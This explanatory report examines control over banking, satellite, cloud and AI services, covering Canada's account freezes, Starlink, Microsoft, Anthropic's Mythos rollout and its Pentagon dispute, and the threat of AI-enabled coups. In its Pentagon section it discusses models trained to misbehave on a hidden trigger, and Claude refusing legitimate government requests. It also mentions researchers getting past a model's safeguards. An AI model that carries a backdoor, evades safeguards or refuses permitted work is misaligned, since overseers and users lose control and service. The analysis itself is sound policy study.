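A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the situation had met the legal threshold for an emergency. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that decision two years later. According to the appeal court's summary of *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that existing laws were inadequate. In its full judgment, the court found that Ottawa had needed more police officers rather than more legal powers.

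The judges also found that the order violated the constitutional right against unreasonable searches, because it required banks to give customers' financial information to the police without a warrant. They did not find that the freezes violated this right, because it protects privacy, and a person who can't use an account has not lost any privacy. The freezes still had no valid legal basis, because the emergency declaration was unlawful. A future government with a valid declaration could therefore argue that it may freeze accounts without a warrant.

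Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes the judgment as a "notable exception" to a wider drift towards government by emergency powers. The Canadian government sees it as "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). The appeal judges accepted that the government had faced a serious crisis that could have become violent. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October to hear the government's appeal, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The parties have until well into 2027 to file their arguments.

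The government held an unusual power over people's money for only eight days, and gave it up on its own long before any court ruled against it. The rulings came years after the protesters got their accounts back, so they matter more for future governments than for the protesters.

### What automated monitoring would change

Banks already use software to check customers against sanctions lists and to search payments for signs of fraud or money laundering. Some of this software follows simple rules, and some uses machine learning to find unusual patterns. Staff then investigate the alerts it produces.

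In Canada, the hardest task for banks was finding designated persons whom the police had not named. If a bank had ten million customers and an employee needed ten minutes to check each one, the search would take 1,000 people about a year. Software could search the same records overnight for donations to a protest group, fuel purchases along a convoy's route or hotel bills near parliament.

A government could then enforce an order like Canada's against everyone its wording covers, including small donors, rather than only a few dozen people on a police list. The extra cost would be low because banks have already paid for the software to fight crime. The software would be repurposed, as Henan's health codes were, but people could lose the means to buy food as well as the ability to travel.

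The software would also make mistakes, because a protester's hotel bill can look the same as a tourist's, and a donor may have given money before the protest became illegal. The appeal court found it "troubling in the extreme" that banks might have to identify people from news and social media. A bank could have just as little reason to trust a numerical risk score, even though the score would look more rigorous.

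The evidence for this kind of political use is much weaker than the evidence for the Canadian freezes. Those freezes show that an elected government was willing to use bank accounts against a protest movement, but the larger, automated version is an inference from what banks' software can already do. Automation would have a limited effect on human refusal, since Canada's banks followed the order anyway. It would mainly remove the discretion they used to apply the order narrowly.

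Some of the tools that Danielsson and Uthemann propose for supervising banks could make such an order easier to carry out. A direct link to a bank's AI could let an authority change, within minutes, what the bank searches for. The Systemic Risk Centre article also suggests that authorities in several countries could share a single AI system to detect money laundering or fraud. Each would train it on its own data and share only the resulting model weights, the numbers that determine how the system works. This would avoid sharing customers' records across borders, but it wouldn't restrict what the finished system could look for. An authority could use new training examples to adapt a system that finds networks of money launderers so that it finds networks of donors.

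## Satellites, cloud services and cyber defence under private control

Replacing Palantir in England's hospitals would take years, which gives the company bargaining power over the health service. Suppliers of satellite links and cloud services can have more immediate power, because they can stop a service within minutes. That decision sometimes comes from the company and sometimes from its home government.

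### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs the satellite internet service Starlink. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Starlink to communicate, stream drone video and aim artillery. Each user has a terminal with a small dish, but SpaceX controls where terminals work, so its staff in California can disconnect a whole area.

In September 2022, Ukraine asked for Starlink coverage as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so it could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage near the Crimean coast. He then corrected himself, because the coverage had never been on.

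Musk reportedly went further later that month, when Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the Kherson region. A Reuters investigation, carried in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), cites three people familiar with the order who said he told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which set back the army's plan to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav, writes Liza Brovko of the Ukrainian news site Babel. Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) adds that surveillance drones suddenly went dark. SpaceX says the report is inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

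Musk admits the refusal over Crimea, but the claim that he ordered the Kherson shutdown relies on anonymous sources. If those sources are right, Kherson was the greater use of power, because soldiers lost a service they were already using in battle. But it did not decide the campaign, since Ukraine had retaken the city of Kherson and the rest of the region west of the Dnipro river by 11 November, according to Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*.

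Later contracts moved some control over Ukraine's use of Starlink from Musk to the US government, but not to Ukraine's. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, but kept the terms secret. Isaacson writes that SpaceX also sold or licensed Starshield, a military version, to US agencies, which could then determine how Ukraine used it. In February 2025, Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk called that report false.

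Starlink is a communications service, and AI played no part in these decisions. Writers on AI cite the case as a precedent because companies supply most advanced AI in a similar way. The model runs on the supplier's computers, the customer sends requests over the internet, and the supplier can close the account.

### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

Cloud services work like this too, because customers rent storage and computing power in the supplier's data centres. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Amnesty International identifies it as Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, and says the unit collected and analysed millions of calls.

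According to Microsoft (2025), its standard terms prohibit this use, and it hired a law firm to lead a review. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records and had not opened any of the ministry's files, because the company promises its customers privacy. The records supported parts of The Guardian's story, including the use of storage in the Netherlands.

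Here a company restrained a state by enforcing its terms of service. But Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get. A supplier that doesn't look at its customers' data will often learn of abuse only through a leak.

The Guardian, quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that within days of the article the unit had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept supplying other services to Israel, including cybersecurity. One company's refusal can make surveillance more expensive and embarrassing, but it can't stop a government that has other suppliers or can build its own system.

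### The prosecutor's email account

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, by executive order. Court staff later told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Quell (2025) also reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that Khan could no longer use his bank accounts in Britain.

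According to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, Smith told reporters that Microsoft's response to the sanctions had involved no "cessation of services" to the court. Microsoft told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the disconnection of the "sanctioned official", and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court.

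Both accounts can be true, because one concerns Khan and the other concerns the court as an institution. Microsoft confirmed in its statement that Khan lost his account but didn't say who closed it. The heise online article *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* describes that question as still in dispute. If the court's own administrators closed the account, Microsoft made a smaller decision than the first reports suggested. Either way, an official of an international court in the Netherlands lost his email after a decision in Washington.

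In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". It develops in three steps.

1. International networks grow around a few hubs, because people gain from using the same services as everyone else.
2. Each hub has to obey the laws of the countries where it operates.
3. A government with legal power over a hub can make it hand over information about its users, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or make it refuse them service, the chokepoint effect.

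SWIFT, the Belgian messaging network that banks use for international payments, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. Sanctions on a person work similarly. US law generally forbids American companies to provide services to people on the sanctions list, so a company has to comply whether or not it shares the president's aims.

Farrell and Newman's idea also helps explain why the two Microsoft cases differ. In the Israeli case, Microsoft applied its own rules to a customer that could leave. Khan could also change his email provider, but the sanctions still applied to him, and any American provider would have had to follow the same law.

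To reassure its European customers, Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European services, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI. But a company may have to obey an order while challenging it, and a promise about whole services may not protect an individual official under sanctions.

### Who got Claude Mythos first

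In 2026 Anthropic, one of the US companies that build the most capable general AI models, had to decide who could use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to defend critical systems. Most software contains vulnerabilities, errors that an attacker can exploit to break in, steal data or crash a machine. Finding serious ones used to take rare expertise. On 7 April, Anthropic said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people.

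Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. It also describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

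The safety argument for giving defenders early access depends on timing, because a person who finds a flaw can write a repair or an attack. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker can use a new flaw immediately, while defenders still have to confirm it, write a patch and persuade millions of users to install it. Early access lets them start first. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then the bottleneck was checking and repairing flaws, not finding them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, so the head start would be short.

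Organisations outside the programme also benefited. If a partner fixes a flaw in Linux, every hospital and ministry that uses Linux can install the patch. But a government agency's own tax or pension software may contain flaws that no partner will look for, and an agency without access has to find those with weaker tools.

### How governments tried to get access

Some US agencies wanted to join, although the Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing terms with the company by mid-April. At the end of April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials reportedly worried about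 security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model early, while Germany's cybersecurity agency could only discuss it with the company, The Decoder reported. No European bank was on the launch list, and euro-area finance ministers pressed for equal treatment, according to The Next Web. In May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the European Commission had tried for weeks to get access without success. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the Commission its own cyber model, so Anthropic did not have a complete monopoly.

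On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program. Many of them work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

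A week later Anthropic gave Glasswing partners a successor, Mythos 5, and released the same model with much stronger safeguards to the public as Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

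The concern turned out to stem from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that weaker models, some of them from other companies, could find the same flaws. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the result still weakens the case for an emergency order. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government approved Mythos 5 on 26 June for a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models four days later.

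Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions, and that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that some European lawmakers described Washington's power as a "kill switch". The order was not a clear case of weaponized interdependence, because American customers also lost access and the stated aim was to prevent misuse, not to pressure Europe. Still, European organisations lost the models overnight and had to wait for Washington to restore them.

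Reducing that dependence would be slow. The European Commission has proposed a package that aims for about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software over ten years. But Fortune (2026) reports that only around 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, and the Commission has not confirmed how it would finance the package.

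### Wider access, and who should decide

Since August, Anthropic has opened Mythos to many more defenders. It first built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, a product that scans a business customer's own code and suggests repairs. Users get the results of the scan but can't give the model other instructions, such as to write an attack, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October, Anthropic began letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). By the end of November, verified US public-sector teams could use the latest version, Mythos 5.2, through a government version of Amazon's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Starting prices have also fallen to $8 and $40 per million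 tokens, about a third of the original rates, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This record supports Anthropic's claim that it meant the restriction to be temporary, and weakens the idea that the company was keeping a lasting advantage for a few favoured customers. But Anthropic's own staff always have access first, which concerns researchers who study exclusive access as a route to a coup. Anthropic also still vets applicants and coordinates the expansion of Glasswing with the US government.

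RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to restrict the most capable models, but asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what an organisation can do if it is refused. Government rules on access raise similar questions. A US executive order of 2 June invites developers to show the government certain models before anyone else, but the threshold for including a model is classified. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a published law that sets out officials' powers to demand access to models.

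Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the UN's trade and development body, makes a broader version of this objection. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), he argues that companies take on "quasi-governance roles" when public services and finance depend on their models. Anthropic took on such a role in April when it chose which banks, software makers and public bodies could look for their own weaknesses first, and those it left out had nowhere to appeal.

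The danger of a public release justified a delay, but it did not require a private company to draw up the list. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, and it wants a law that lets government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. No such body existed in April, and setting one up could have used up most of the head start. That is a good defence of Anthropic's first list, but it weakens with each new model that companies and officials hand out in the same way.

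### Electricity and water

There is no documented case of a company or government using AI in an electricity or water system to extract a political concession. The power and water organisations that joined Glasswing got a model that finds software flaws but does not run their pumps or power lines. If they lost access to it for two weeks, as Mythos 5's users did in June, they would find fewer flaws but could keep supplying their customers.

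An AI supplier would have much more leverage over a utility that used its software to balance electricity supply and demand minute by minute. Losing that service could cause blackouts, much as the loss of Starlink left Ukrainian units without drone video. The utility would be far less exposed if it could run the software on its own computers or still had enough trained staff to operate the grid without it.

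## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli defence unit that had broken Microsoft's terms. Early in 2026 Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits on what the US military could do with its AI. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other.

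### Two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the government disputed very little of it. In 2025 the agencies got their own version, Claude Gov, and the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed many of its usual rules for these customers, allowing them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software rather than a person decides whom to kill. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance while both limits were in force.

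In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth's clause requires only that a use be lawful, whereas Anthropic's terms also required the contract to permit it. The Pentagon's own lawyers are usually the first to judge whether a use is lawful.

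Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models would weaken his objection about reliability but strengthen the one about outdated law. The limits were also narrow. A ban on autonomous warfare might not cover a system like Israel's Lavender, because a person briefly checked its targets.

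### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

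Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have covered work unrelated to the military, such as an army boot supplier using Claude to write its advertisements.

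On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. Talks continued, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the measures. The company estimated that the measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stayed in force. It filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws to impose them, and challenges under one of those laws go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

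### Can Anthropic switch off Claude on a military network?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. This is a reasonable worry for a military, since SpaceX can disconnect Starlink terminals in a war zone from California. Whether an AI developer can do the same depends on where the model runs.

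Ordinary customers use Claude on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company operates, so Anthropic can change the model or cut customers off. For the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic hands over a copy of the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down that copy, or see what users ask it. It also can't patch the copy like normal software. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before anyone uses it. By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

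Anthropic cannot shut the model off after handing it over, but it can influence what the model will do by training it beforehand.

1. The developer trains the model on many requests, including some that it wants the model to refuse.
2. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.
3. Every copy of the weights has the same tendency, with no connection to the developer.
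4. The model also applies what it has learned to new requests, so it may refuse some that nobody meant to forbid.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Training may not have been the only cause of the refusals, because that version also has separate safeguards that can block a request as it arrives. Claude Gov's monitoring only records risk scores and can't block requests. Anthropic can't see the scores.

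The government later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model "in advance", before delivery. This is much harder to rule out, because while testers can find a refusal by trying the right prompt, a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only in response to a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million set it off, 10,000 random test prompts would have about a 1% chance of revealing it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model for the situations in which it plans to use it, and decides itself when to install a new one. The government did not claim that its audit had found anything malicious.

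The government also conceded that Claude's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The risk of a hidden trigger is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, but the Pentagon needed a particular reason to distrust Anthropic to single it out.

Anthropic could also stop delivering new models. Its old ones would keep working but become outdated, and the Pentagon would have months to find a replacement. By contrast, the Ukrainian soldiers who reportedly lost Starlink during an offensive had no time to find one.

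### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Her case concerned Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. That 2010 law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive information systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin read it as a law against covert acts such as planting malicious code, and she thought Anthropic's open insistence on contract terms was a different matter.

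The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth's letters to the congressional committees did not discuss any. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do so.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement, and Michael's memo listed the company's hostile behaviour in the press as one reason its risk level had risen. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public.

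The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without saying anything publicly. But it also said that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed that risk, so the fact that Michael was still trying to close a deal on 4 March suggests that it was not the government's real concern. Lin drew the same conclusion from the government's later interest in using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work.

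Lin also found that the government had violated due process by acting before Anthropic had a chance to answer the case against it. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, so it does not have to use Claude.

### The Washington ruling

The other designation rests on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security. This law is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Its definition can more easily include a supplier that is not an enemy of the United States.

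In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The judges weighed the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

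On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the two judges cited the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

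This reasoning holds even if Anthropic has no off switch, because an operation suffers if Claude refuses a task partway through, whether or not anyone at Anthropic has touched the model. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority rejected the retaliation claim. It concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports more AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Stanciuc quotes the majority's conclusion that "the President and the Secretary of War" must decide how to balance the risks.

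The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply chain risk. Since she voted against the designation, she presumably thought Anthropic's conduct did not meet that definition. She had strongly criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing.

The majority's argument is strongest on the refusals, because a model can refuse a legitimate military request without anyone acting in bad faith. But every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so this argument could apply to any of Anthropic's competitors. The one refusal Lin examined, at the CDC, involved the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. The dispute over the overseas operation also looks smaller in her account. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, apparently the same one, while talking to a software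 vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision, although Congress's words point to other kinds of threat.

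| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, and the designation under the 2010 law | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |
| Main motive, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
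| Fair procedure? | No | Yes |

Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Anthropic's victory in California removes the basis for the government-wide ban, but the military and its contractors still can't use Claude in Pentagon systems. The courts disagree about the government's motive. The majority in Washington denied that it was Anthropic's support for AI regulation, whereas Lin's finding was mainly about the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. A court could accept the majority's point without rejecting Lin's.

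On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree. He based this on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is weak evidence for a forecast.

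### Who should set the limits

The main democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that if missions depend on a company's AI, the company should not keep control over its lawful military uses.

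Someone also has to interpret the limits, for instance by deciding when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An officer under attack can't reasonably wait for the company's approval.

Still, Anthropic could refuse only the use of its own product. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A refusal would come much closer to a veto if one company's model were far better than the rest, or if all the leading developers refused together. The argument from elections also doesn't justify everything the Pentagon did. It is a good reason to buy from someone else, but not to make contractors end unrelated business with Anthropic.

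The opposing argument is that if AI does the work of analysts who could have refused to spy on the public, the developer's staff may be among the few people outside government who can still refuse. This check is weaker if the government can punish a developer for refusing, and legislators have put nothing in its place.

Punishing one company can also influence others. Trade associations told Lin their members feared similar treatment. At the July hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a clear answer when asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

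Anthropic's terms were a weak check. The company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would probably have needed a leak to discover a violation, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit. Anthropic's leaders chose the limits themselves and could drop them without asking anyone. A government can also switch to a supplier that sets no limits. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was more serious in this respect than the designation, because carrying it out would have removed the company's option to withdraw.

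### If the other side held power

Suppose a future Democratic president wants the military to search Americans' purchases and online posts for signs of support for right-wing militias, and the Pentagon's lawyers find a legal way to do it. A software company with conservative owners refuses to take part. The defence secretary calls the company untrustworthy and designates it a supply chain risk. People who support Hegseth's decision would have to accept this one too, and accept judges deferring to it in the same way.

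People who defend Anthropic's right to refuse some military uses of its models have to accept that other companies have the same right, even when they hate the result. Elon Musk, also a private owner, decided how his product should be used in a war when he refused to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea, and his decision limited Ukraine, a democracy that was defending itself. An AI developer with large business interests in China could forbid the US military to use its models to defend Taiwan.

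Both examples support a rule close to Lin's. A company may refuse to sell on terms it dislikes, the government may buy elsewhere, and officials may call a supplier a sabotage risk only if they have evidence that it is one. This rule would protect companies from punishment whoever is in office, but it would do little to restrain the military, because the next supplier may not ask for any limits.

### What Congress has and has not decided

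Congress passed laws in 2010 and 2018 on how the Pentagon may exclude suppliers that could sabotage its systems, but neither covers what the military may do with AI. When Hegseth set his deadline, no statute banned lethal autonomous weapons outright. The Pentagon's main rules on them were in its own directive, which a defence secretary can change without a vote.

Congress's many surveillance laws mostly restrict how agencies collect information, but AI changes what agencies can do with it afterwards. An agency might lawfully hold travel, purchase and phone records on millions of people but have too few staff to read them. An AI system could combine those records into a profile of each person without collecting anything new, so the agency would not need another warrant. Every step could be lawful, in which case terms allowing "all lawful uses" would permit the profiling.

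As long as Congress does not legislate, the Pentagon's position leaves these choices largely to the executive, and Anthropic's leaves some of them to companies willing to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues propose requiring approval from Congress. Legislators would not have to adopt Anthropic's limits. They could, for example, permit autonomous weapons under set conditions. A company that still refused to supply them would then be opposing a decision by elected representatives, rather than deciding a question they had left open.

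## The AI-enabled coup: replacing the people a seizure of power needs

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in weapons that decide on their own whom to kill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that Claude would make mistakes. Weapons that made no mistakes would raise a different problem, because a machine built to obey its commander would follow orders that soldiers can refuse, such as firing on a crowd or arresting a judge.

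An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the possibility in *AI-enabled coups*, published in April 2025. Nobody has carried out such a coup, and it would take AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Research on ordinary coups still offers some ways to test the idea.

### How often coups happen and succeed

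The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who keep a public list of coups, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

A separate list, the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, contains 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. About 54% of the attempts that went ahead succeeded. The success rate of all plots must be lower, because some conspirators give up or get caught before they act, and no list can include a conspiracy that nobody discovered.

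Coups are rare in rich, long-established democracies. Londregan and Poole studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found a strong link between coups and poverty. Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, counted 90 democracies that broke down between 1789 and 2008. Military coups ended 55 of them, and executive takeovers ended 27. In an executive takeover, an elected leader undermines democracy from within, usually by abolishing or manipulating elections. Once a democracy has lasted about two decades, the danger of a military coup drops sharply. Svolik estimates that this drop is equivalent to the annual risk of breakdown falling from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. He found no such drop for executive takeovers.

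Treisman (2021) writes in *Is democracy in danger?* that coups against democracies have become much less common, so elected insiders are now the greater threat. He estimates an extremely low risk of any democratic breakdown in a country with the income and political history of the United States.

These estimates depend on future coups resembling past ones, in which plotters needed soldiers. If a leader could seize power without soldiers, two centuries of data would be much less useful for predicting coups.

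### Twenty people who could refuse

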